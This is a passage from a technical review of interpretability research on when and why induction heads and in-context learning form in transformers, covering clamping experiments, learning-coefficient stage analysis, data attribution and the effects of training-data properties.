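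They also tried a method that needs less compute because it uses only saved checkpoints from a normal run. They gave the induction head perfect attention at each checkpoint and measured the remaining loss, which should show how well the network had learned to copy. This loss still dropped abruptly across checkpoints, even though copying develops smoothly when the other parts are clamped throughout training. In a normal run, better copying does little to reduce the loss until the matching works, so copying also develops late. Checkpoints alone could therefore make a part look hard to learn when it develops late because it depends on the others.

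Clamping also helped to explain differences in timing. Increasing either the number of characters or the number of labels delayed the phase change, and the two delays looked similar in the ordinary loss curve. With the other parts clamped, the researchers found that more characters slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels did the reverse. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they didn't test this.

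### Several heads with the same function

A formation date is harder to define when a model has several induction heads. In the character experiments, the second layer had eight heads, and all of them showed some induction-like behaviour by the end of training. Head 3, the strongest, appeared first. The network reached about 98% accuracy with Head 3 alone, but it also reached about 98% with Head 3 removed and the others kept. Removing any other single head made almost no difference.

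The induction heads therefore add to one another's output and can compensate when one is missing. Keeping one head and removing the rest showed each head's contribution more clearly than removing single heads, because a head's accuracy on its own closely tracked how strongly it attended to the correct label. The first layer was similarly redundant. Three previous-token heads fed into the induction heads, with no fixed pairing between the two groups.

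The extra heads weren't necessary for learning the task. When the researchers allowed only one second-layer head throughout training, each head they tried eventually learned the task, but later than the full network did. The order in which heads learned also depended on which others were present. Head 1 was the second to appear in the full network but among the slower ones to learn by itself. When a particular head forms therefore depends partly on the other heads, and it can differ from when the model first becomes able to complete patterns.

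### How context length affects formation time

The clamping experiments explain the shape of the drop but don't predict when it will happen. Muşat and colleagues derived a prediction for a simplified two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The model receives a list of N items, each followed by its label, and then a query item, and it must output the query item's label. The items and labels are random vectors of length D, and the model has 28D² weights, or 280,000 when D is 100.

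Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, however large D is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the average over all possible data, and that rotating all the item vectors leaves the data unchanged. Under these assumptions, training does not favour any direction over another, so each block of weights keeps a simple form that one or two numbers can describe. The model has 19 of these numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters.

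At the end of training, only three of the 19 were large. The first, α, makes each label attend to the item just before it. The second, β, makes the query attend to the label whose item matches. The third, γ, sends that label to the output. Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained the model with the other 16 held at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner. These three correspond closely to the three subcircuits in the clamping experiments, although the two teams used different methods.

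The three numbers grow in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them:

1. An untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly and returns an average of everything in the prompt. The correct label is part of that average, with a share of about 1/N, so γ can already reduce the loss a little. The time it needs is proportional to N.
2. Once γ works, β can improve. Its only clue is the faint trace of each item that an untrained first layer passes on to the label after it. This trace also shrinks as 1/N, so the gradient for β is proportional to 1/N² and the time it needs grows with N².
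3. When β and γ are both in place, α receives a strong gradient and grows quickly.

The total time until the circuit forms is therefore proportional to N² for long prompts, so going from 50 pairs to 100 should make it take about four times as long. Muşat and colleagues found the same pattern in training runs of the simplified model. The first stage also resembles the plateau in the character task, where the network split its answer between the two labels in the prompt.

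In the clamping experiments on the character task, supplying attention to the previous token from the start made little difference. This seems to conflict with the account above, because supplying that attention should save time if α is the last part to form. It probably didn't because the first layer also had to learn to write the token's identity into the residual stream. The simplified model doesn't have to learn this step, since its architecture stores each layer's output separately. When both the attention and the writing were supplied in the clamping experiments, the drop did become much shorter.

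The N² result needs stronger assumptions than the 19 pseudo-parameters do. It assumes that only α, β and γ can change, that all input vectors are orthogonal, and that the query always matches the last pair. N is the number of pairs in a synthetic prompt, so the formula doesn't give the number of training tokens a language model needs for a given context window. Natural text contains many short-distance repetitions, and a model may be able to learn from those first.

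Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) relax some of these restrictions in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extending the approach to transformers with more layers and heads and to a wider range of tasks, including multi-step lookups. They prove that weights that start in a certain low-dimensional space stay there throughout training, but they have only experimental evidence that weights starting elsewhere move towards it. When several circuits could solve the same task, the random starting weights determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. The time at which a circuit forms in one run may therefore not hold for another, even with the same architecture and data.

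### What a formation date should report

The experiments are good evidence that induction heads form abruptly in small models. But how abrupt a change looks also depends on how researchers record and plot it.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a change can be dated. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, a window of two billion tokens contains about 40 checkpoints, enough to show the shape of the curve. Most of their large models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. If the ICL score is low at 2.1 billion and high at 4.3 billion, it may have jumped within a few million tokens or climbed steadily throughout. Measurements that changed at different times within the same gap can also appear to have changed together. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the coincidence weaker evidence in the large models.

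How sudden a change looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of the training tokens takes up the same width, so a change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens looks as steep as an equally large one between 50 and 100 billion, even though the second takes 20 times as many tokens. On a linear axis for a run of 137 billion tokens, the window from 2.5 to 5 billion takes up less than 2% of the width, so even a gradual rise within it would look like a step.

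A threshold can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a head's prefix-matching score rises steadily from 0 at one billion tokens to 1 at five billion. If a researcher counts it as an induction head once its score passes 0.5, it appears to form at three billion tokens, and a graph of the number of induction heads jumps by one. With a threshold of 0.2, it appears to form at 1.8 billion, and with 0.8, at 4.2 billion. Muşat and colleagues also use a threshold, counting a pseudo-parameter as having emerged when it first reaches one half. Accuracy can hide gradual change in the same way, because the network's answer changes only when the correct label becomes more probable than the alternative, however long its probability has been rising.

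Even without a threshold, two accurate measurements can give different dates for a circuit's formation. In the product model, all three numbers have doubled by step 250, while the loss has barely moved. A researcher who could read the numbers directly would say the circuit was already forming, but one who had only the loss would date its formation about 200 steps later.

A defensible date for the formation of induction heads is an interval in training tokens, from the last checkpoint where the mechanism is absent to the first where it is clearly present. It should be reported with the checkpoint spacing, any threshold used, and the full curves for the behaviour and for individual heads. Ablating those heads at checkpoints on both sides of the interval can show whether the behaviour had begun to depend on them. Repeating the run from other random starts shows how much the date varies, and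 training a one-layer model with the same settings helps to rule out changes in the learning rate as the cause. The interval doesn't identify the data responsible, since their influence can be spread over the whole run.

By this standard, Olsson and colleagues have fairly strong evidence for when induction heads formed in their small attention-only models. They used closely spaced checkpoints, plotted separate curves for ICL and for each head, ran ablations throughout training and included a one-layer model for comparison, but they had only one training run per model. For their 13-billion-parameter model, the evidence indicates only that ICL and induction heads both appeared within the same wide interval.

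## Dividing a training run into stages

Olsson and colleagues could tell when induction heads formed because they already knew the circuit and had a score for it. A researcher who doesn't know which circuits a model will form has no such score to plot. Researchers in developmental interpretability therefore look for stages in the training run first, then work out what the model learned in each. Their main tool is a number they can compute at every checkpoint without knowing any circuit in advance.

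The number comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which covers statistical models, including neural networks, in which many different weights give the same outputs. The loss is degenerate at a given setting of the weights if changing them in some direction leaves the loss unchanged. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024; revised journal version 2025), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues proposed that changes in degeneracy during training accompany changes in what a transformer computes.

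### Measuring degeneracy by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the loss is around a particular set of weights, w*. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Some loss functions add a logarithmic factor.)

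With a single weight w and the loss w², a tolerance of ε allows values from −√ε to √ε. The volume is the length of this interval, 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

| Tolerance ε | Length of the interval for w² | Length of the interval for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the first interval to a tenth of its length and the second to about a third. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to λ, because its interval doesn't shrink. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their contributions add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A model with d weights that each affect the loss like w² has an LLC of d/2. The LLC is therefore something like half the effective number of parameters, and a lower value means a simpler solution.

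The LLC depends on how quickly the valley around w* narrows as ε shrinks, not on how wide the valley is at a given ε. The loss 100w² has a valley only a tenth as wide as that of w², but both have an LLC of 1/2 because both widths shrink in proportion to √ε. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that researchers often use to measure flatness, is 100 times larger for 100w² than for w². But it is zero at the minimum for both w⁴ and an unused weight, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

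### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Measuring this volume directly is impractical in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead use the average loss of weights that a random sampler visits near the checkpoint:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples, and β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the sampler favours low losses. The sampler visits weights w with a probability proportional to

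exp(−nβ · ℓ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

where ℓ(w) is the loss and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards the checkpoint. In a degenerate region, the sampler can move around without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

The formula gives the right values for the two simple losses. Suppose nβ is 100 and there is no pull. For the loss w², the sampled weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/200, so the average loss is 0.005, and multiplying by 100 gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 0.0025, which gives 1/4.

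For a real network, the sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights.
2. Draw a small batch of data, record the loss and compute its gradient.
3. Change the weights by a small step that combines a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times to produce one chain.
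5. Run several independent chains, leaving out the first part of each if the sampler needs time to settle.
6. Average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.

Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of their language model, with nβ set to 21.7. At that setting, the LLC rises by 8.6 when the gap between the sampled losses and the checkpoint's loss widens by 0.4 nats. The full curve took about 200 hours on one GPU. They used the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother.

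### How far to trust the estimates

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and checkpoints taken during training are usually not minima. The sampler may therefore find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint and give a negative estimate, which is impossible for a true LLC. The problem may be worst during a rapid change. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, which examines how a model learns to predict line breaks, reports that such a change temporarily produces a direction of negative curvature, which cannot exist at a local minimum.

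Hoogland and colleagues reply that their estimates were stable throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They add that Lau and colleagues recovered the correct coefficient from trained weights that may not have been exact minima. This evidence is more reassuring for checkpoints close to a minimum than for those far from one, where Hoogland and colleagues find it surprising that the method works. They speculate that the estimator may measure the LLC of some other function, for which the current weights are a critical point. For now, an estimate from the middle of training is a repeatable measurement of the loss near the checkpoint, but nobody has proved that it is the LLC.

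The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, it doesn't converge before the chain ends. If the pull is too weak, the chain escapes to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator in 299 experiments on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known. The right step size varied between networks and between regions of the weight space. The definition itself also requires choosing how far "nearby" extends, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out.

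Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings by trying a grid of values and inspecting how the estimate developed along each chain. Batch size made little difference, and neither did dataset size above a certain threshold. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) concede that they can't guarantee the estimates are accurate for transformers, because nobody knows the true values. They do expect the order to be right, so that a higher estimate means a higher true coefficient. Dividing a run into stages mostly requires the right order, because it depends on where the curve rises, falls or levels off.

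### Stages in two training runs

Hoogland and colleagues place the boundaries between stages at plateaus in the LLC curve. The reason comes from Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. In Watanabe's theory, almost all of the probability goes to the region of weights with the lowest value of

n · ℓ + λ · ln n

where ℓ is the loss in that region, λ is its LLC and n is the number of samples. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 30. With 1,000 samples, A comes to about 569 and B to 607, so the simpler region wins. With 2,000 samples, A comes to 1,076 and B to 1,028, so the more accurate region wins. The probability moves from A to B somewhere in between, and before and after the move the LLC stays roughly constant.

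This is only an analogy, because ordinary training adjusts a single set of weights. Still, some researchers also use this tradeoff between loss and complexity to explain why in-context learning fades. Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates, with training steps on a logarithmic scale, and marked a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic scale and how close to zero the slope must be. Once researchers fix these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement.

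The first model was a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
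| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions matched the frequencies of token pairs in the training data about as closely as they ever did. Erasing the information about each token's position barely changed the loss during LM1, but made the predictions worse from LM2 onwards.

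The induction circuit formed over three stages. In LM2, its future heads began to write to and read from the same parts of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any change. The two previous-token heads strengthened during LM3 and LM4. In LM4, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose and the model gained in-context learning. The heads had therefore begun to connect at least 2,000 steps before these scores rose.

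The second model was a transformer with MLPs and about 50,000 parameters, trained on in-context linear regression for 500,000 steps. Every training prompt used a new task drawn from a normal distribution, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising a fixed set of tasks.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learned to predict zero whatever the prompt |
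| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples in the prompt |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | It got worse still on these inputs, and more weights went to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

A model that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero, because the tasks average to zero. The language model also began with the best prediction it could make without using earlier tokens.

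In LR3 and LR4 together, the loss fell by only 0.12, while the LLC fell by about a third of its earlier rise. In-context learning kept improving on typical prompts but deteriorated on prompts with much larger inputs than usual, which the loss curve doesn't show. Many weights in the final normalisation step, which rescales the vectors before the output, went to zero. The model then read its prediction from a few dimensions of the residual stream, and changes to the others no longer affected the loss. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC.

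The theory explains rises in the LLC better than falls. The LLC rises in the move from region A to region B, as it does in the usual accounts of networks learning increasingly complex functions. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower n · ℓ + λ · ln n, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation of such falls as an open problem. They say the same of the small drop in LM3, which they suggest comes from interactions between heads.

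The division into stages was fairly repeatable. In five runs of each model, with different starting weights and data orders, the LLC curve showed LM1 to LM4 and LR1 to LR5 every time. LM5 split into two further stages in three of the five language-model runs, where the late estimates were noisy. For the regression model, measures based on the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries. The loss curve also clearly showed two of the four, so the LLC mainly helped there by dividing the long period when the loss barely moved.

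The LLC can show that something changed but not what. To interpret the stages, Hoogland and colleagues used measurements such as prefix matching, from earlier work on induction heads. If a model had unfamiliar circuits, researchers would still have to work out what each stage meant. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large changes to appear as separate stages, so a smaller circuit could form within a stage without producing a plateau.

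### The complexity of single heads

The LLC of the whole model combines the effects of all its weights. Wang and colleagues refined it in two ways, using the same small language model. The weight-refined LLC covers a single component, such as one attention head, because the sampler changes only that component's weights. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on another kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the training data.

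Early in training, the weight-refined LLC curves of the different heads looked alike. They later separated into groups. A clustering algorithm given only the curves divided the heads into the same types as an analysis of their behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorise common token combinations. In the second layer, the heads with the highest LLCs had memorised the most combinations. Induction heads had low LLCs. A short rule describes what they do, so this fits the idea that the LLC measures complexity.

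The two induction heads had nearly the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, but when the LLC was measured on code, one head had a clearly higher value. From this difference, Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in repetitions that are common in code. They removed each head in turn and looked at the tokens where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher value, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. This result supports the prediction, but it comes from selected examples in a small model.

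The heads' roles also changed during training. At about step 8,500, the heads that would become induction and previous-token heads by the end were still helping to predict simple token combinations of the kind a one-layer model can learn.

### When training data has its influence

Dividing training into stages shows when a model changes but not which data change it. Influence functions estimate how the loss on one example would change if another example had slightly more weight in training. The classical version gives one number for each pair of examples and assumes that training ends at a single, well-defined minimum. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that influence changes as the model learns, so they estimate it at each checkpoint, an approach they call stagewise data attribution.

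Their estimate uses a sampler similar to the one for the LLC. It records the losses on examples i and j for many weights near the checkpoint, and defines the influence as

influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

If nearby weights with lower loss on i also have lower loss on j, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. Giving i more weight in training would then lower the loss on j.

The theory predicts a peak when a model moves between two solutions. At that point, the sampled weights are spread over both, which adds the following term to the covariance:

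π(1 − π) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

Here π is the probability of the new solution, and Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in loss between the solutions on the two examples. If the new solution lowers both losses by 2 nats, the term is 0.36 when π is 0.1 and rises to 1 when π is 0.5. The term is largest for examples where the two solutions' losses differ most.

Lee and colleagues first tested this on a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. Training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but made it worse at "sparrow" later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern over time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers displayed the sampler settings that best matched the retraining. In a more direct test, they left out "dog" for only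 100 passes through the data. The effect on "cat" was largest around pass 6,000, where the estimated influence also peaked.

They then studied Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints. In the 14-million-parameter model, tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to influence one another after as few as 128 steps. The influence grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. The public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show the transition in detail, so the team retrained the model from scratch, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 20,000. The new run used the same text in a different order and ran on different hardware, so it wasn't an exact copy.

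At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the losses on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so the second halves had only repetition in common. The influence between second halves rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. The influence between first halves, or between first and second halves, did not change in this way.

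The induction scores of the heads that became induction heads rose at about the same time as the influence. Lee and colleagues write in the text that the scores began to rise just before the influence did, but their graph caption describes the two as rising together. Either way, the influence didn't show the heads forming any earlier than the scores did. It has the advantage that researchers can track it without measuring attention heads, although they did have to know that repetition was the pattern to test.

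Like the LLC stages, these results are largely retrospective, because the researchers compared curves from finished runs. Someone who already knows when induction heads formed can easily find a matching feature in another curve. Lee and colleagues address this concern with an experiment in which they changed the training data at different times. They also acknowledge that the theory still lacks a link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

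In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps in each of several runs. In each run, they multiplied the loss on tokens that continue a repeated pattern by four during one 500-step window. They describe five such runs but list six windows, the first starting at step 0 and the last at step 5,000. All the runs used the same starting weights and data order as a control run without the extra weighting, so any difference from the control came from the intervention.

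In the control run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference, except that the induction score stayed high for longer after its peak. Extra weight in later windows made heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000, and the score rose steeply during the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000. The control run's influence curve matched this order, since the correlation between losses on repeated patterns rose fastest when extra weight helped.

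The same data can therefore help or hinder the formation of induction heads depending on when the model receives more of it. Because all the runs started from the same weights, the experiment doesn't show how much the useful window would shift with different starting weights. It also tests only the timing that the influence curve indicates, so the evidence for the LLC stage boundaries is still their agreement with other measurements and their recurrence across five runs.

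## Varying the training data

Lee and colleagues varied when a model's training gave extra weight to one kind of data. To find out which features of the data produce in-context learning (ICL), researchers instead train several networks on data that differ in one property and compare how the networks develop. They keep the architecture, the amount of training and, ideally, the starting weights the same.

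A property of the training data can affect whether ICL appears, how soon it appears and how strong it becomes. A single measurement during training may not distinguish these effects. Suppose a network trained on repetitive data develops ICL at step 10,000, and one trained on less repetitive data develops it at step 60,000. A test at step 50,000 would suggest that ICL requires repetition, even though repetition only made it appear sooner.

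It is also hard to change one property of the training data without changing others. Adding classes to a dataset of fixed size makes each class rarer, and lengthening the context gives the model more tokens at every step. A convincing experiment therefore needs a control that reproduces the side effect without changing the property being studied.

### Burstiness and the number of classes

Chan, Santoro and colleagues ran such experiments on the character task in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Their transformer had 12 layers, and its prompts contained eight labeled drawings, as in the 2023 study by Singh and colleagues. The labels were fixed, so both in-weights learning (IWL) and ICL were always possible.

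The researchers mixed two kinds of sequence. In the bursty ones, three of the eight drawings shared the query's class. In the rest, they picked every class at random from 1,600. The query's class appeared among the eight drawings in only about 0.5% of these sequences, so copying a label almost never helped. The share of bursty sequences therefore determined how often ICL was useful.

Their ICL and IWL evaluators had the same design as those of Singh and colleagues, except that the ICL evaluator used only characters the network had not been trained on.

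| Property | What the researchers varied | Effect of increasing it on ICL | Effect on IWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | Share of bursty sequences | Stronger | Weaker |
| Number of classes | 100 to 1,600, then 12,800 | Stronger | Weaker |
| Variation within a class | One image, one image with random noise, or 20 drawings by different people | Mostly stronger | Weaker |

More classes make IWL harder because the network has more associations to store and sees each one less often. With 100 classes, a given character is the query 16 times as often as with 1,600. But when Chan and colleagues compared the networks after the same number of exposures per class, the one with 1,600 classes was still much slower to learn the labels.

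To get 12,800 classes, they rotated and mirrored the drawings, which also gave some symmetrical characters several labels. An O, for example, looks the same after rotation but counts as a new class. In a separate experiment, they gave every class several possible labels and kept the label consistent within each sequence. This also strengthened ICL. If a character has five equally likely labels, a network that ignores the prompt can be right only one time in five, while a network that copies the label of a matching drawing in the prompt can always be right. Some of the gain from 1,600 to 12,800 classes may therefore come from ambiguous labels.

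Variation within classes made the network rely more on the prompt, which surprised the researchers. Drawings by 20 people are harder to match than identical images, so the variation made ICL harder, but it impaired IWL more.

ICL needed both bursty sequences and a large number of classes. It also depended on the architecture, since recurrent networks with the same number of parameters didn't learn in context from the same data. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, without attention. These results support the claim that burstiness and the number of classes affect how strong ICL is in this task. They don't establish a general minimum for either, especially since some of the networks lost their early preference for ICL as training went on.

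### Skewed class frequencies

In all of those experiments, every class was equally common overall, and no network was good at both ICL and IWL. Chan and colleagues then made some classes much more common than others, using a Zipf distribution. The frequency of a class in this distribution depends on its rank r, from the most common to the rarest:

frequency of class r ∝ 1 / r^a

The exponent *a* sets the skew. For 1,600 classes, the formula gives these shares:

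| Exponent *a* | Most common class | Ten most common classes together | Class ranked 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 37% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 0.00006% |

With an exponent of 0, the networks used ICL but not IWL. As the exponent rose, ICL on new characters weakened and IWL on the ten most common classes improved. At an exponent of 1, both were high in the same network. Word frequencies in many languages have about the same skew. Chan and colleagues call this a coincidence and say the value is specific to their training setup.

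The table suggests why a moderate skew works. At an exponent of 1, the network sees a few classes often enough to memorise them, but more than 60% of the drawings still come from the other 1,590 classes, for which the prompt is the better source. At an exponent of 2, so few classes make up most of the data that memorising them is nearly enough.

The two abilities coexisted because the network applied them to different classes. When the prompt contained no matching example, its accuracy on rare training classes stayed at chance at every exponent, so it never memorised them. The reported accuracies are averages over steps 400,000 to 500,000, and the best exponent might be different at another point in training.

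In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced the effects of burstiness, the number of classes and skewed frequencies with a simplified classification task and a minimal network that had only attention layers. These effects therefore don't depend on the details of Omniglot or on having 12 layers. Reddy also built a three-parameter model of the sudden change, in which the network learns three nested quantities one after another, much as α, β and γ develop in the account by Muşat and colleagues.

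### Task diversity in regression

Task diversity, the number of distinct tasks used to generate the training sequences, is the closest equivalent in the regression experiments to the number of classes. Raventós and colleagues varied it in 2023 and found a threshold below which transformers behaved like the memorising solution and failed on new tasks. Above the threshold, their predictions were close to ridge regression, the generalising solution. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) also treats the transition as sharp and attributes it to differences in how fast a network learns the two solutions.

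Some of this change follows from the formulas. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with training tasks +1 and −1, the memorising solution predicted 0.96 and ridge regression predicted 0.40. With four training tasks spread evenly over the normal distribution, at about −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15, the memorising solution predicts 0.43 from the same single example. This is much closer to ridge regression's prediction because any likely new task is now close to one of the training tasks.

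Covering the space this well takes far more tasks in higher dimensions. Four values along each of eight dimensions make 4⁸, or 65,536, tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers began to generalise at a number of tasks where the two formulas still gave different predictions and the memorising solution would have had a lower training loss. The threshold therefore depends on what the network learns, and can't be calculated from the data alone. It also depends on the length of training, since a network whose predictions are close to those of ridge regression may later move to the memorising solution.

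### Predicting when induction heads form in text

With ordinary text, researchers can't set the number of classes or tasks, but they can control how much text the model receives at each update. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence).

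For each model, they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint, fitted three connected straight lines to the resulting curve and used the first bend as the emergence point. They then fitted this equation for the number of updates before it:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Each update processes B · C tokens, so the equation for the number of tokens is

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

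The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. For three of the settings they trained, the equations give the following predictions:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates before emergence | Tokens before emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |

Whether induction heads form sooner therefore depends on whether training is measured in updates or tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed for them to form by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. Larger batches also left the models with weaker induction heads at the end of the billion tokens, so a change that makes the heads form in fewer updates can reduce their final strength.

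Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 35 models, including six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of that agreement is automatic, because both quantities include the batch and context sizes. In a stricter test, they fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the equation explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

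Model size made no detectable difference. But all six Pythia models had the same batch and context sizes, so the evidence for the two exponents comes only from the models with at most 350 million parameters.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many passages of the training text contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. When only 30% of passages did, induction heads didn't form. Above that level, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and reach a higher value. The rise also tended to begin earlier with more repetition (rank correlation −0.64), but this trend wasn't statistically significant, and there were too few runs to rule out a real effect.

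### How often a pair recurs and how reliably

The share of passages with a repeated pair is a crude measure of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that occurred earlier in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. A token that comes straight after an identical one doesn't count as a repeat.

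These ten words serve as an example, with each word treated as one token: "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran off".

| Repeated token | What followed it before | What follows it now | Repeated pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "the" | dog | cat | No |
| Third "the" | dog, cat | dog | Yes |
| Second "dog" | saw | ran | No |

Three of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.3. One of the three leads to a repeated pair, so the reliability is 1/3. Multiplying the two gives 0.1, the share of positions that complete a repeated pair, where an induction head could have helped.

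To vary these quantities separately, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text. They imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence and trained 60 models, one for each combination. From the highest prefix-matching score in each model, they estimated a boundary above which induction heads form:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

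The fitted boundary is a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9. The fit is approximate, since at a frequency of 0.1, heads failed to form at reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 but formed at every tested value from 0.3 up. For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues suggest thresholds of 0.1 to 0.2 for frequency and 0.1 to 0.15 for reliability. They base these on how often pairs recur in 32-token contexts, where induction heads were absent or very weak.

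The most informative comparison is between two datasets with the same number of repeated pairs, one with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, and the other with those values swapped. Induction heads formed only in the first, probably because copying is right 90% of the time there but only 10% of the time in the second. The number of repeated pairs doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out the cases where copying would have failed.

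Repetition alone wasn't sufficient. In another experiment, with fully synthetic data, the researchers made the underlying probability of each token independent of the token before it, then imposed a frequency and reliability of 0.9. No head reached a high prefix-matching score, although other measures showed some copying. When each token did influence the next, heads formed at these high values whatever the distribution of token frequencies. The distribution mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in the dataset that combined Zipf-distributed tokens with groups of tokens that behaved alike.

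### Tracing induction heads to training documents

Those models learned from generated sequences or selected passages. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, started from the original training text of the smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and estimated how much each sequence contributed to an induction head:

influence of sequence z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

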